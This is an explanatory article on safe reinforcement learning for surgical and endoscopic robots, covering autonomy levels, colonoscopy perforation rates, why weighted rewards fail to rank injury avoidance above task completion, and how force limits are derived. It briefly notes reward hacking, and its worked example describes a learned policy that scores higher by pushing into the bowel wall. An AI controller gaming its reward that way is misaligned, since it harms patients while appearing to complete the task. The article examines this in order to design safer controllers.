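# Safe reinforcement learning for surgical and endoscopic robots: what must be guaranteed beyond task completion

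## Surgical and endoscopic robots and how their controllers learn

A surgical robot is a motorised machine that moves instruments or a camera inside a patient's body. In almost every system that hospitals now use, a clinician steers throughout and the computer turns hand movements into motor commands. Over the past decade, researchers have tried to give part of the steering to software that learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch concerned with what the software must not do while it learns and works. This matters in surgery because a controller can tear the bowel while moving an instrument to where the surgeon wanted it.

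### The machines and who steers them

A flexible endoscope is a long, bendable tube with a camera at its tip. A doctor passes it through a natural opening into a lumen, the open channel inside the bowel, the airway or another hollow organ. Steering it by hand is awkward because the doctor has to rotate, push and lean on the tube at its base while working the levers or knobs that bend the tip, guided by a picture that moves and turns (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*). In the surveys that paper cites, between 37% and 95% of practitioners report injury or pain from the work.

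In a robotic endoscope, the doctor works a controller, and motors push, pull and bend the tube. Intuitive's Ion and Johnson & Johnson's Monarch do this in the airways and the urinary tract. Ion also maps and displays a route through the airways. MedTech Dive reports that Ion's newer software adjusts the view along that route when a lung nodule has shifted since the scan. The doctor still makes nearly all the decisions about where to go.

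The colon is harder because it changes shape as the scope moves through it, but robots for the digestive tract are reaching the market anyway. In September 2026, Neptune Medical announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its Triton 1 robot for use throughout the colon. Becker's ASC's *invendo medical GmbH receives FDA clearance for invendoscopy E200 System* records an earlier clearance for a robotically assisted colonoscope. According to 动脉网's *达芬奇全新手术机器人获批，杀入奥林巴斯腹地* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the FDA cleared Intuitive's digestive-tract robot, the IG1000, on August 7, 2026, under a product code for gastroscopes, but Intuitive is not selling it yet.

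Catheter robots push, pull and twist a thin wire and a hollow tube inside blood vessels, guided by live X-ray. Examples include Corindus's CorPath GRX and the LIBERTY system, which the FDA has cleared for peripheral vessels, those outside the heart and brain (Today's Medical Developments, 2026). Yang and colleagues think remote control alone has not justified the price of such robots, since it adds cost and time without a clear benefit to patients, and that some autonomy is necessary. Some of them build these robots, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Access to treatment is a stronger argument for autonomy, because removing a clot from a brain artery takes specialists whom many rural hospitals lack, and a robot that could do the difficult navigation would let local staff start sooner.

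Most people picture a surgical robot as a multi-arm system. A surgeon at a console controls several arms, which hold a camera and rigid instruments inserted into the abdomen through small cuts. Intuitive's da Vinci has long been the leading system. Medtronic (2026) announced in November that its competing robot, Hugo, had FDA clearance for general surgery, and MedTech Dive reports a clearance for CMR Surgical's Versius Plus for gallbladder removal. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* page describes a device of this class as "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control.

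### Degrees of autonomy

Researchers grade surgical robots on a scale from Level 0 (no autonomy) to Level 5 (full autonomy). *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applied a version that starts at Level 1 to the 49 surgical robots it found in FDA clearances from 2015 to 2023. The FDA put all 49 in the same moderate-risk class, whatever their level.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots among the 49 | Example |
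|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 | CorPath GRX (catheters) |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon reviews | 3 | TSolution One (bone milling) |
| 4 and 5 | Acts more widely under supervision (4) or with no surgeon at all (5) | 0 | none |

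Sources can assign different autonomy levels to similar robots. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, puts robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4, while Lee and colleagues place a bone-milling robot at Level 3. Both describe the same division of work, in which the surgeon approves a plan and then watches while the robot cuts. A technical report from the standards body IEC offers a better way to describe autonomy. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the IEC considers separately who generates the options, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the execution. For a learned endoscope controller, these four answers are more useful to a safety reviewer than a single level that combines them.

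FDA clearance also implies less evidence than an outsider might expect. Of the 49 robots, the FDA cleared 44 because their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, and only 19 had clinical test data. Two makers told the FDA that they used machine learning, for aids such as camera control and digital measurement. These clearances set no precedent for a learned policy that drives an instrument through soft tissue.

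Companies have started to announce plans to automate parts of surgery. In *EndoQuest to Bring AI-Powered Vision and Precision to Endoluminal Robotic Surgery*, EndoQuest Robotics promises "select autonomous surgical tasks" on its next platform. The company's current robot, which doctors steer, does not yet have clearance. Becker's ASC's *FDA clears final trial stage for robotic GI surgery system* describes a 50-patient trial in which doctors use the robot to cut lesions from the lining of the lower bowel.

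In September 2026 the FDA issued a 50-page draft guidance on what makers of robotically assisted devices should submit. Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026) reports that it covers delay in the control system, instrument motion, software and clinical data. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked the agency to settle questions about animal testing and simulation. The FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announces a separate public workshop on autonomy for December 2 and 3, 2026.

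### Learning by trial and error

Suppose a robotic colonoscope has to get its tip round a bend in the colon, with no doctor's hand on the controls.

The controller receives an observation and issues an action several times a second. The observation might be the camera picture, the angle of the tip and the length of tube inside the patient. The action might be three numbers: how fast to push or pull the tube, how far to bend the tip up or down, and how far to bend it left or right. The policy is the rule that maps the observation to the action. In current work it is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers. After each action the controller receives a reward, a number that scores the step, such as a point for each millimetre of progress and a large bonus for clearing the bend. An episode is one attempt, from the start position until the tip clears the bend or time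 runs out.

The state is the whole physical situation, including the shape of the colon, the course of the tube behind the camera, and the force at every point where the tube touches the wall. The policy observes only part of this. When the tip presses into the wall, the image becomes a red blur, and a light touch and a hard push can look much alike. Behind the tip, the tube may be bowing outward and stretching the bowel out of the camera's view. A force sensor would help, but few endoscopic robots on the market have force feedback, according to 动脉网. The standard name for this kind of task is a partially observable Markov decision process (Qian and Ren, 2023, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics*).

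Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here π is a policy, r_t the reward at time step t, and T the last step of the episode. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Episodes vary because bends differ and the policy may act partly at random, so the formula takes the average, 𝔼, over all the episodes the policy might produce, with no separate term for the worst one.

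Researchers often search for a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and changes the network to make those actions more likely. It removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a small fraction in one round, which keeps one lucky batch from ruining a policy that already works. This restraint on policy updates does not limit how far or how hard the instrument moves.

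Qian and Ren describe a PPO controller that holds an ultrasound probe against a surface. It observes the contact force and receives a reward when the downward force is in a suitable range and the sideways force stays small. Its designers could reward gentle contact because they had a force sensor to measure it.

Imitation learning instead trains a policy on recordings of experts, so that it reproduces what the expert did in response to what the expert saw. It needs no reward and no dangerous experiments, but it does need many recordings, which are scarce in surgery. The policy also has no example to follow if it drifts into a situation the expert never encountered. A reinforcement learner encounters such situations during training and can learn to recover from them, including in ways no surgeon would use. The two approaches can also be combined. One ultrasound project that Qian and Ren list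 used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations.

For some tasks, engineers should plan the robot's path instead of having a controller learn it. Yang and colleagues note that when the target is known in advance, established planning and control methods apply, in some cases with provable guarantees. Soft tissue is harder to plan for because it deforms in ways that are difficult to model and that vary between patients. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, argue that learning from interaction avoids the need for an explicit tissue model. Without that model, however, engineers lose part of the basis for a proof. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues also identify reward hacking as a standing weakness, in which a policy finds a shortcut that satisfies the reward but defeats its purpose.

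### From simulator to patient

Training happens almost entirely in simulation. An untrained policy acts more or less at random and may need thousands of episodes, or far more, to become competent, so it can't be trained from scratch in a patient. A simulator can reset the colon after every tear, vary its bends, and calculate the contact force at each point of the wall, which no clinical endoscope measures.

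Testing then moves through stages. Al Zaabi, Al Maashri and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Endorobotic and AI Technologies in Colorectal Cancer Screening*, sort the evidence on colon robots into computer models, bench tests, preclinical work and clinical studies. For a learned controller it helps to split the middle more finely:

- **Simulation** tests the policy against the designer's own model of tissue.
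- **A phantom**, a physical model of anatomy in plastic or silicone, adds real friction, a real camera and delays in the motors.
- **Excised tissue**, usually from an animal, adds the stretch and slipperiness of real bowel, without breathing or blood flow.
- **A living animal** adds breathing, muscle contractions and bleeding, in anatomy that differs from a human's.
- **The patient** comes last.

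Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies of learned surgical control, including imitation learning, and found that most of the evidence came from simulation. They found no report of a reinforcement-learning policy acting autonomously inside a living human. Explicit safety constraints, formal verification and evaluation along regulatory lines appeared in fewer than 3% of the applied studies.

Success rates can fall sharply when a controller moves from simulation to hardware. Only seven studies in that review tested the same task in both settings. On hardware, the change in success rate ranged from a gain of 10 percentage points to a loss of 50. Average position errors, where studies reported them for both settings, differed by at most 0.61 mm. Seven studies of different tasks cannot establish a typical change, but they show that developers cannot infer the success rate on hardware from the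 simulated rate alone.

Transferring a learned controller to a new patient can be as hard as transferring it to new hardware. Qian and Ren report that a policy for steering an ultrasound probe to a standard view of the spine succeeded in 92% of trials on patients it had trained on and 46% on new patients. A colonoscope controller trained on one set of bends has to generalize in the same way when it is used on a held-out anatomy (a patient model that was not part of its training).

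### What a success rate leaves out

For the bend described earlier, a designer might give 100 points for getting round it and subtract one point per time step to encourage speed. One policy drives the tip into the outer wall and keeps pushing until the wall deflects it round the corner. This takes 40 steps and scores 60. Another policy stops when the picture blurs, pulls back, finds the dark opening of the lumen again and bends towards it. This takes 70 steps and scores 30. Both policies have a success rate of 100%, but training favours the first because it scores higher.

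Even with a penalty for injury, the pushing policy may still score higher. Suppose it perforates the bowel wall in one episode out of 1,000, and the designer subtracts 1,000 points each time. Its average falls by about one point, to 59, still far above the careful policy's 30. These numbers are invented, but the objective does average rewards across episodes in this way. One remedy is to count unsafe events separately from the reward and set a limit on them.

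Clinical trials already report task completion and safety separately. Neptune Medical reports that in the first human study of Triton 1, the scope reached the far end of the colon in every patient, and it lists the absence of adverse events as a separate result. The announcement does not give the number of patients, so the safety result is hard to interpret. Research on learned controllers has often reported only task completion.

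Taking into account how hard a probe presses can make its positioning less accurate, as one comparison in Qian and Ren shows. Researchers trained software to guide novices in placing a heart-imaging ultrasound probe, which goes down the oesophagus. The average position error was 2.72 mm for the version that ignored pressure and 8.15 mm for the version that took it into account. Ranking the two by accuracy alone would therefore favour the version that ignored pressure.

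## Why avoiding injury must rank above reaching the target

### How a colonoscope injures the bowel

Most perforations in colonoscopy come from mechanical force, usually when the doctor pushes the scope forward and its tip or side tears the colon wall. *2017 WSES guidelines for the management of iatrogenic colonoscopy perforation* (de’Angelis, Di Saverio and colleagues, 2018) also lists twisting the scope too hard and bending its tip back to look behind as causes. Perforations caused by force tend to be large. More than half of all perforations occur in the sigmoid colon, the S-shaped stretch just above the rectum.

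The scope can also injure the bowel well behind the camera. When the tip stops at a bend and the doctor keeps pushing, the tube bows into a loop and stretches the bowel around it. Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, call looping the most frequent cause of pain in the procedure and a contributor to perforation. Their simulator models only the tip, as a rigid capsule 36 mm long, so it leaves looping out.

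Gas can also injure the colon. Doctors inflate the colon to see inside it, and too much pressure splits the wall, most often in the caecum, the far end of the colon, where the muscle is thin and the channel is wide. According to the case report *Pneumothorax, Pneumomediastinum, Pneumoperitoneum, Pneumoretroperitoneum, and Cervical Emphysema After Colonoscopy*, high pressure can force the muscle fibres apart, and the inner lining then bulges through the gap and may burst.

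Removing polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer, adds another risk. Doctors often cut them off with an electric current, and the heat can damage the full thickness of the organ wall. A hole may not appear until 24 to 72 hours later. If a controller steers the endoscope but does not inflate the organ or cut tissue, any injuries it causes will come mainly from the endoscope's tip and tube.

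### How often it happens

Suchanek, Ambrozova and colleagues (2026), in *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic*, report 63,265 preventive colonoscopies recorded in the Czech screening registry in 2025. Doctors attributed 51 perforations to the colonoscopy itself (0.08%, or about 1 in 1,240). They removed polyps in 34,253 of the examinations and attributed 67 perforations to that step (0.20%, or about 1 in 510). The lower rate is the fairer comparison for a controller that only steers the endoscope.

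A Korean registry shows a similar perforation rate for therapeutic colonoscopies and a much lower one for diagnostic colonoscopies. *Evaluation of Morbidity and Mortality in Iatrogenic Colonic Perforation During Colonoscopy* (Adebisi, Onobun and colleagues, 2024) cites the registry's counts of 44 perforations in 21,071 therapeutic procedures (about 1 in 480) and 12 in 63,602 diagnostic ones (1 in 5,300). The diagnostic rates may differ partly because the Korean figures are grouped by the purpose of the whole procedure, while the Czech figures are grouped by the step that caused the perforation. The 51 Czech cases can therefore include examinations in which the doctor also removed polyps.

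The word "diagnostic" is easy to misread in this literature. Lu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of colonoscopy-related adverse events in older adults aged over 65 years*, use it for patients who came with symptoms, whether or not the doctor removed anything. They found 18 perforations per 10,000 colonoscopies in that group and 8.5 in people who came for screening. The pooled rate was also higher in older patients, at 6.7 per 10,000 between 65 and 80 and 23.8 above 80.

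True perforation rates are probably higher than the published ones. In *The risk of bleeding and perforation from sigmoidoscopy or colonoscopy*, Kindt, Martiny and colleagues (2023) pooled screening studies and estimated 53 severe perforations per 100,000 people after a single screening colonoscopy, and 88 per 100,000 after a colonoscopy that followed a positive stool test. They rated all the evidence as very low quality and consider their estimates conservative because most studies did not look for harm adequately.

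### A hole and an abandoned examination

A perforation lets bowel contents leak into the abdomen, where they can cause peritonitis (infection of the abdominal lining) and sepsis. Endoscopists notice only 45% to 60% of perforations while the scope is still inside. If they see a hole smaller than about 1 cm in time, they can often close it with clips. Success rates ranged from 59% to 100% in the studies de'Angelis and colleagues collected. Otherwise the patient may need emergency surgery, and a delay of more than 24 hours makes a bigger operation more likely. De'Angelis and colleagues report that 5% to 25% of perforations are fatal, depending on the delay and the patient's other illnesses. Adebisi and colleagues report about 11%, but several of their studies included perforations unrelated to colonoscopy, so their figure is a poor guide here.

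An abandoned examination usually leaves the patient as they were. The doctor withdraws the scope, and the patient can come back for another attempt or have a CT scan of the colon instead. De'Angelis and colleagues recommend this when the scope is hard to advance in a diagnostic or screening examination. When a trainee is handling the scope, they recommend that the senior doctor readily take over or stop the examination.

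Stopping a colonoscopy early still has drawbacks. Al Zaabi and colleagues point out that the CT scan exposes the patient to radiation, and that anything suspicious on it means a colonoscopy after all. The 2026 review *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* links incomplete examinations to missed growths in the part of the colon the scope never reached and to more cancers before the next scheduled check. The decision to stop can be reversed later only if somebody follows it up.

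### What a weighted sum leaves out

Corsi and colleagues write that avoiding perforation takes precedence over reaching the end of the colon. Their reward function has no such ordering. It gives 10 points for reaching the end and subtracts 0.01 for touching the wall, so a policy would have to touch the wall in 1,000 time steps before those penalties cancelled the bonus. (Their main method adds a separate limit on contact, which is the more promising part of the work.)

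*Safe Navigation for Robotic Digestive Endoscopy via Human Intervention-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later endoscope controller that also earns 10 points for reaching its target. It loses 2.5 points each time a human expert has to take over, 0.5 for each step in which the way ahead is out of the camera's view, and 10 if the scope returns to its starting point without human intervention. The last penalty is presumably meant to stop the policy from turning round by mistake. As written, though, it penalises backing out as heavily as four expert takeovers, even though a cautious doctor would sometimes back out.

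Better numbers would not remove the underlying problem, as two hypothetical routes through the same colon illustrate. Route A reaches the target in 99% of runs and perforates the bowel in 1 of 200 runs. Route B reaches it in 90% and perforates the bowel in 1 of 2,000. Reaching the target earns 10 points, and a perforation incurs a penalty that the designer must choose.

| Penalty for a perforation | Average score, route A | Average score, route B | Higher score |
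|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.90 | 9.00 | A |
| 100 | 9.40 | 8.95 | A |
| 200 | 8.90 | 8.90 | tie |
| 1,000 | 4.90 | 8.50 | B |

Route A wins until the penalty passes 200, even though it perforates ten times as many patients. So the designer picks 1,000 to be safe. Now take another pair: route C reaches the target in 99% of runs and perforates in 1 of 1,000, and route D matches route B. With a penalty of 1,000, C scores 8.9 and D scores 8.5, so the riskier route wins again. This pair needs a penalty above 1,800. In general, the safer of two routes scores higher only if

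$$\text{penalty} > 10 \times \frac{\text{difference in completion rate}}{\text{difference in perforation rate}}$$

and the right-hand side grows without limit as the two perforation rates approach each other.

Each colonoscopy involves a different colon, so a designer has no short, fixed list of routes from which to calculate a penalty large enough to make the safer route in every pair score higher. Very large penalties also make learning erratic. If a policy perforates the colon once in 2,000 episodes, more than three-quarters of 500-episode training batches will contain no perforation. When a batch does contain one, the penalty will outweigh everything else in that batch.

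### Safety first, stated exactly

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, prove that no single score can express this kind of priority. Their argument starts from an axiom they call Safety First. Let p and q be any two gambles whose possible outcomes are all safe, and let o† be the unsafe outcome, here a perforation. Then

$$\varepsilon\, o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\, p \;\prec\; q \qquad \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0$$

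where ≺ means "is worse than". In words, adding any chance of a perforation, however small, makes p worse than q, however attractive p was.

A single score cannot always rank avoiding injury above reaching the target. Suppose reaching the target scores 10, a safe abandonment scores 0 and a perforation scores −L. A policy that perforates with probability ε and otherwise reaches the target averages 10(1 − ε) − Lε, which is above zero whenever ε is smaller than 10/(10 + L). However large the designer makes L, a policy with a small enough risk of perforation will still outscore safe abandonment. In the classical theory of rational choice, von Neumann and Morgenstern ruled out such a strict ranking with the continuity axiom, which requires that some mixture of the best and worst outcomes be exactly as good as the one in between. Safety First breaks that axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues build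 on Hausner's 1954 result that preferences obeying the other axioms can still be represented numerically if each option gets a list of numbers.

The comparison then works like the order of words in a dictionary, hence the name lexicographic. If R is the probability of a perforation and S the expected performance on the task, policy 1 is better than policy 2 when

$$R_1 < R_2, \quad \text{or} \quad R_1 = R_2 \ \text{ and } \ S_1 > S_2$$

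The second number matters only when the first is tied. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed training algorithms based on this lexicographic ordering, proved that they converge to policies that are optimal under it, and used the algorithms to impose safety constraints.

Under lexicographic priority, route B is better than route A because it leads to perforation less often, and no one has to choose a penalty.

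### The objection from inaction

A strict ranking also decides too many cases on injury alone. B would still beat A if it reached the target in only 1% of runs, and a policy that left the scope at the entrance would beat them both because it would cause no perforations. A route that perforates once in 2,001 runs and reaches the target in 10% of them would beat one that perforates once in 2,000 and reaches it in 99%. Two measured risks are almost never equal, so reaching the target would hardly ever affect the choice.

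A policy that stands still also does harm, because the purpose of colonoscopy is to find cancer. How much harm it does depends on the patients. Suppose 10,000 people go through each of the two invented routes, with 50 perforations on route A and 5 on route B. Route B prevents 45 perforations, which would save between 2 and 11 lives at the death rates that de'Angelis and colleagues give. But it also leaves 900 more examinations unfinished. In the Czech registry, doctors found cancer in 0.5% of screening colonoscopies in 2025 and in 2.8% of those that followed a positive stool test. At those rates, 4 or 5 of the 900 people would have cancer if they had come for screening, and about 25 if they had come after a positive stool test.

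Some of those cancers would lie in the part of the colon the scope did see, and a prompt second examination would catch most of the rest. But prompt follow-up can't be assumed, since only 58% of Czechs with a positive stool test had a colonoscopy within six months. That figure is for first examinations, and patients whose colonoscopy failed may behave differently. If they behaved the same way, about 10 of the 25 would still not have been re-examined after six months. A delayed cancer diagnosis and a death from perforation are different harms, and this rough count doesn't show which route is better. For patients with a positive stool test, though, it is no longer obvious that the safer route does less harm.

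So the objection is right about absolute priority. Shakerinava and colleagues agree that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where people cannot trade one goal for another, and they think such cases may be uncommon in practice.

### The reply: a limit on risk, then the task

Doctors are expected to keep harm below a limit and also to finish the examination, so medicine doesn't give avoiding injury absolute priority either. De'Angelis and colleagues put the maximum acceptable perforation rate for diagnostic colonoscopy at 0.1%. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* gives 95% as the recommended minimum rate of reaching the caecum in screening colonoscopy.

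Thresholded priority also compares risk before performance, but the designer sets a risk limit δ and treats every policy at or below it as equally safe. The first comparison therefore uses the larger of R and δ instead of R. With δ at 1 in 1,000, route A is ruled out because its risk exceeds the limit. Route B and standing still tie on safety, and B ranks higher because it reaches the target. Route C, with exactly 1 perforation in 1,000, also qualifies and beats B on completion. Standing still remains the fallback when no other policy is safe enough, as it is for a careful endoscopist.

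In 2015, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib proposed a related rule that allows each objective to fall short of its best value by up to a set amount, called slack, to improve the next objective. The two rules are the same here because the lowest possible risk is zero, so a slack of δ is equivalent to a risk limit of δ.

One problem with a threshold is that a policy already below it gains nothing by becoming safer. In a path-planning example from Shakerinava and colleagues, a planner with a nonzero risk limit cuts through part of the unsafe region because that route is shorter. Training may well produce a policy right at the limit, so people should set a limit of 1 in 1,000 only if they would accept that rate in actual use.

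The risk limit also has to hold for each patient, not just on average. Suppose only routes A and B exist and the average risk must not exceed 1 in 1,000. The policy with the highest completion rate then picks between them at random, taking route A in one run out of nine. Its average risk is exactly 1 in 1,000, and it reaches the target in 91% of runs, compared with 90% for route B alone. But one patient in nine gets a route with five times the permitted risk, and choosing those patients at random would be indefensible in a hospital. Shakerinava and colleagues note that the best policies for constrained problems may have to act at random, while strict lexicographic policies never need to.

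Training is also harder with thresholds. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier methods as heuristics without guarantees. Most standard training methods rely on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it, but the equation does not apply to these problems. Tercan and Prabhu add that some of the earlier methods never reached the goal. Such a failure would raise the objection from inaction again, this time because of a fault in the software.

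### Who should set the limit

Developers have tended to set the safety limit themselves, partly with performance in mind. Corsi and colleagues chose their limit on wall contact so that the capsule would be safer without losing reward. This is a sensible way to get a first experiment working, but it ranks reaching the target above avoiding injury, because the limit is only as strict as task performance allows.

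Setting the limit means judging how much injury is acceptable for the amount of cancer found, and professional societies already make that judgement for doctors. Besides the 0.1% ceiling, de’Angelis and colleagues cite the American gastroenterology societies, which accept at most 1 perforation in 500 colonoscopies overall and 1 in 1,000 when screening healthy people. It makes sense for the same bodies to set the limits for a robot, together with patients' representatives, and for regulators to hold the manufacturer to them. Engineers would then express the limit as something a controller can measure, such as a maximum contact force, and run enough trials to show that the controller meets it.

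The existing ceilings are a loose standard for a machine, however, because they mark the point at which a clinic should worry, and ordinary practice can be better. Czech endoscopists reached the caecum in 98.3% of preventive colonoscopies in 2025 while perforating 0.08% of patients during the colonoscopy itself. Neither hypothetical route comes near that performance. A reviewer should send both back, because route A exceeds the 0.1% ceiling fivefold and route B misses the 95% minimum for completion.

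A single limit will not suit every patient either. In patients over 80, Lu and colleagues found a rate more than twice the 0.1% ceiling, with human doctors at the controls. The benefit of finishing may also be smaller at that age. *Outcomes of Screening Colonoscopy in Older Adults*, a matched cohort study from 2026, found that colonoscopy detected more cancers, but that deaths from any cause over five years were about as frequent as in the comparison group. Societies and regulators can set limits for groups of patients, but an 82-year-old and their doctor should decide whether to do the examination at all and whether a robot should steer it.

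## Writing a clinical requirement as a constraint

A controller can't use a limit of 1 perforation in 1,000 colonoscopies to choose its next command. It can't observe a perforation before causing one, and a single patient doesn't provide a rate to compare with the limit. Engineers therefore limit something the robot can measure throughout the procedure. Training, verification and safety filters then enforce that limit, so they protect the patient only to the extent that the measured quantity predicts perforation.

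### From a harm to a rule

Take the colonoscope at the bend again. The harm is a tear where the tip pushes into the outer wall, and the obvious quantity to measure is the force between the two. Write f_t for that force at time step t and f_max for the limit, which should lie below any force that damages the wall. The rule is then

$$f_t \le f_{\max} \quad \text{for every time step } t$$

A robot that waits until its sensor shows f_max will break this rule, because the sensor may read low and the tip keeps moving while the robot reacts. Suppose the limit is 1 N, the sensor can be off by 0.1 N, and each further millimetre of pushing adds 0.2 N. At 10 mm per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the tip travels another 2 mm and the force rises by 0.4 N. The robot therefore has to react at a reading of 0.5 N. At half the speed it could wait until 0.7 N. (Some safety filters make a similar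 allowance with a formula called a barrier function.)

The numbers in that example are invented, but real designs can leave even less time to react. *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Two Device Navigation of Cerebral Vessels* (Robertshaw, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated controller that feeds a wire into brain arteries at up to 40 mm per second and makes a decision about every 0.135 seconds. At full speed, the wire advances more than 5 mm between decisions, and most of the target arteries are only about 2 to 3 mm wide. If the controller checked a force limit only once per decision, it would react too late unless its maximum speed were lower.

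The rule also has to state which movements it blocks. If it stopped all movement once the force exceeded the limit, the scope would stay pressed into the wall, so the rule should still allow any command that lowers the force, such as pulling back. A rule for loss of view needs the same exception, blocking forward movement while the lumen is out of view but still allowing withdrawal.

For some harms the designer must also decide what counts as one event. *Comparative verification of control methodology for robotic interventional neuroradiology procedures* (Jackson, Crinnion and colleagues, 2023) sets such a rule for wires that enter the wrong vessel. An event begins when the wire is more than 10 mm into a vessel off the planned route, and another can begin only after the wire has come back to less than 5 mm. Without the gap between the two distances, a wire moving slightly back and forth across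 the 10 mm mark could be counted as dozens of errors. The rule allows a wire to go 9 mm into the wrong branch, which may be acceptable in a large neck artery but would be far too loose near an aneurysm, a thin-walled bulge that can burst.

| Harm | Measurable stand-in | Sensor needed | In clinical devices? | What the stand-in misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perforation | Force between tip and wall | Force sensor in the tip, or an estimate from motor load or tube shape | Rarely | Force along the tube behind the tip, gas pressure, unusually weak tissue |
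| Looping | Length of tube fed in, minus the distance the tip has gained | Position sensors in the motors, plus tip tracking | Motor sensors yes, tip tracking in some systems | How far the loop stretches the bowel |
| Loss of view | Size and position of the dark lumen in the picture, or the picture's brightness | The endoscope's camera | Yes | Pressure behind the camera. Fluid can also trigger a false alarm |
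| Entry into a no-go zone | Distance from the tip to a boundary drawn on the patient's scan | Tip tracking, matched to the scan | In some systems | Tissue that has moved since the scan, and the rest of the instrument |
| Excessive speed | Speed of the tip | Position sensors in the motors, plus tip tracking | Motor sensors yes, tip tracking in some systems | Slow pushes that still tear. With motor sensors alone, the jump when a stuck tip comes free |

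Force is the hardest of these to measure in a patient. The 2021 review *Robotics in neurointerventional surgery* found that no commercial robot for treating brain vessels gave the operator any sense of touch, and it described force sensors in catheter tips as experimental. Recent da Vinci systems have force feedback, but their rigid instruments have more room for a sensor than a thin wire does.

Researchers often avoid the problem by using force only in simulation. Robertshaw and colleagues penalised high forces during training, and their finished controller needs no force sensor. This makes it easier to build, but nothing checks the force during the procedure. *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models* (2026) reports mean and maximum tip force in simulation, but the only measures it lists for both simulation and the physical phantom are success rate, procedure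 time, distance covered and training steps.

Another option is to measure force outside the body. *Autonomous navigation of a magnetic colonoscope using force sensing* (Huang, Yen and colleagues, 2021) describes pulling a colonoscope through a training model with a magnet on a robot arm, and placing force sensors between the arm and the magnet. The paper suggests using the measured pull as a proxy for discomfort and tissue damage. This proxy is awkward because the pull can fall when a fold catches the scope and leaves it stuck against the bowel wall. The magnet moves on without the scope, and the pull weakens as the gap between them widens.

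### Where the force limits for vessels come from

Robertshaw and colleagues compare their results with a "vessel rupture threshold" of 1.5 N, which they took from a 2023 study by Jackson and colleagues. That study started from a 2005 report by Saito and Togawa that a needle 0.4 mm wide pierced the wall of a white rabbit's vein at 0.15 N.

Jackson and colleagues derived two limits from this figure. They divided it by ten, as a safety factor, to get a maximum desirable target of 0.015 N. They thought this was probably too cautious, because arteries plausibly withstand more force than veins, and human arteries more than a rabbit's. So they also multiplied the rabbit figure by ten, as an estimate for human arteries, and made the resulting 1.5 N an absolute requirement. When nine radiologists steered simulated catheters, the force exceeded the lower limit at more than 60 points on the vessel model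 in an average run, but no contact reached the upper limit, so whether the runs count as safe depends on which limit is used.

A later measurement gives a rough check on the multiplication. *Manual, Joystick, or Haptic Control?* (Jackson, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit of 0.70 N, the average force at which facial arteries gave way when Pavicic and colleagues pushed a 27-gauge needle into them. That needle is also about 0.4 mm wide. The force is a little under five times the rabbit figure and less than half the 1.5 N limit. Robertshaw and colleagues report that no force in their earlier evaluations exceeded 1.0 N, which is well under the 1.5 N limit but doesn't show that the forces stayed below 0.70 N.

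Even 0.70 N is a poor choice for a hard limit, because it is an average. If the puncture forces were normally distributed, with the reported standard deviation of 0.29 N, half of the punctures happened below 0.70 N and about one in six below 0.41 N. A limit meant to protect every patient should come from the weakest arteries in the sample. Jackson and colleagues call their limit highly conservative because wires and catheters are much more flexible than needles. They are probably right that a blunt wire needs more force to puncture an artery, but neither needle experiment shows how much more.

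The 2 N limit comes from a separate group of studies and has even less to do with rupture. Jianu's doctoral thesis, *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025), counts any time step at 2 N or more as unsafe and credits the figure to *An MR-Safe Endovascular Robotic Platform* (Kundrat, Dagnino and colleagues, 2021). In that study, seven clinicians steered catheters through silicone models of arteries, by hand and with a robot, while a sensor under the model recorded the force. The mean force was between 0.4 and 1.0 N and the average peak between 1.2 and 3.7 N, depending on the task.

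These figures show how hard trained people push on silicone, not how much force tears an artery. In three of the four tasks the average peak was above 2 N, both by hand and with the robot, so a controller that kept to 2 N would be gentler than the clinicians were. That is a reasonable requirement for a robot, but it doesn't make 2 N a safe force. The sensor also measured the force on the whole model, including friction along the catheter, rather than the force at the tip. An earlier chapter of Jianu's thesis describes forces below 0.2 N, a tenth of the later chapter's limit, as typically enough to steer a catheter without risking damage.

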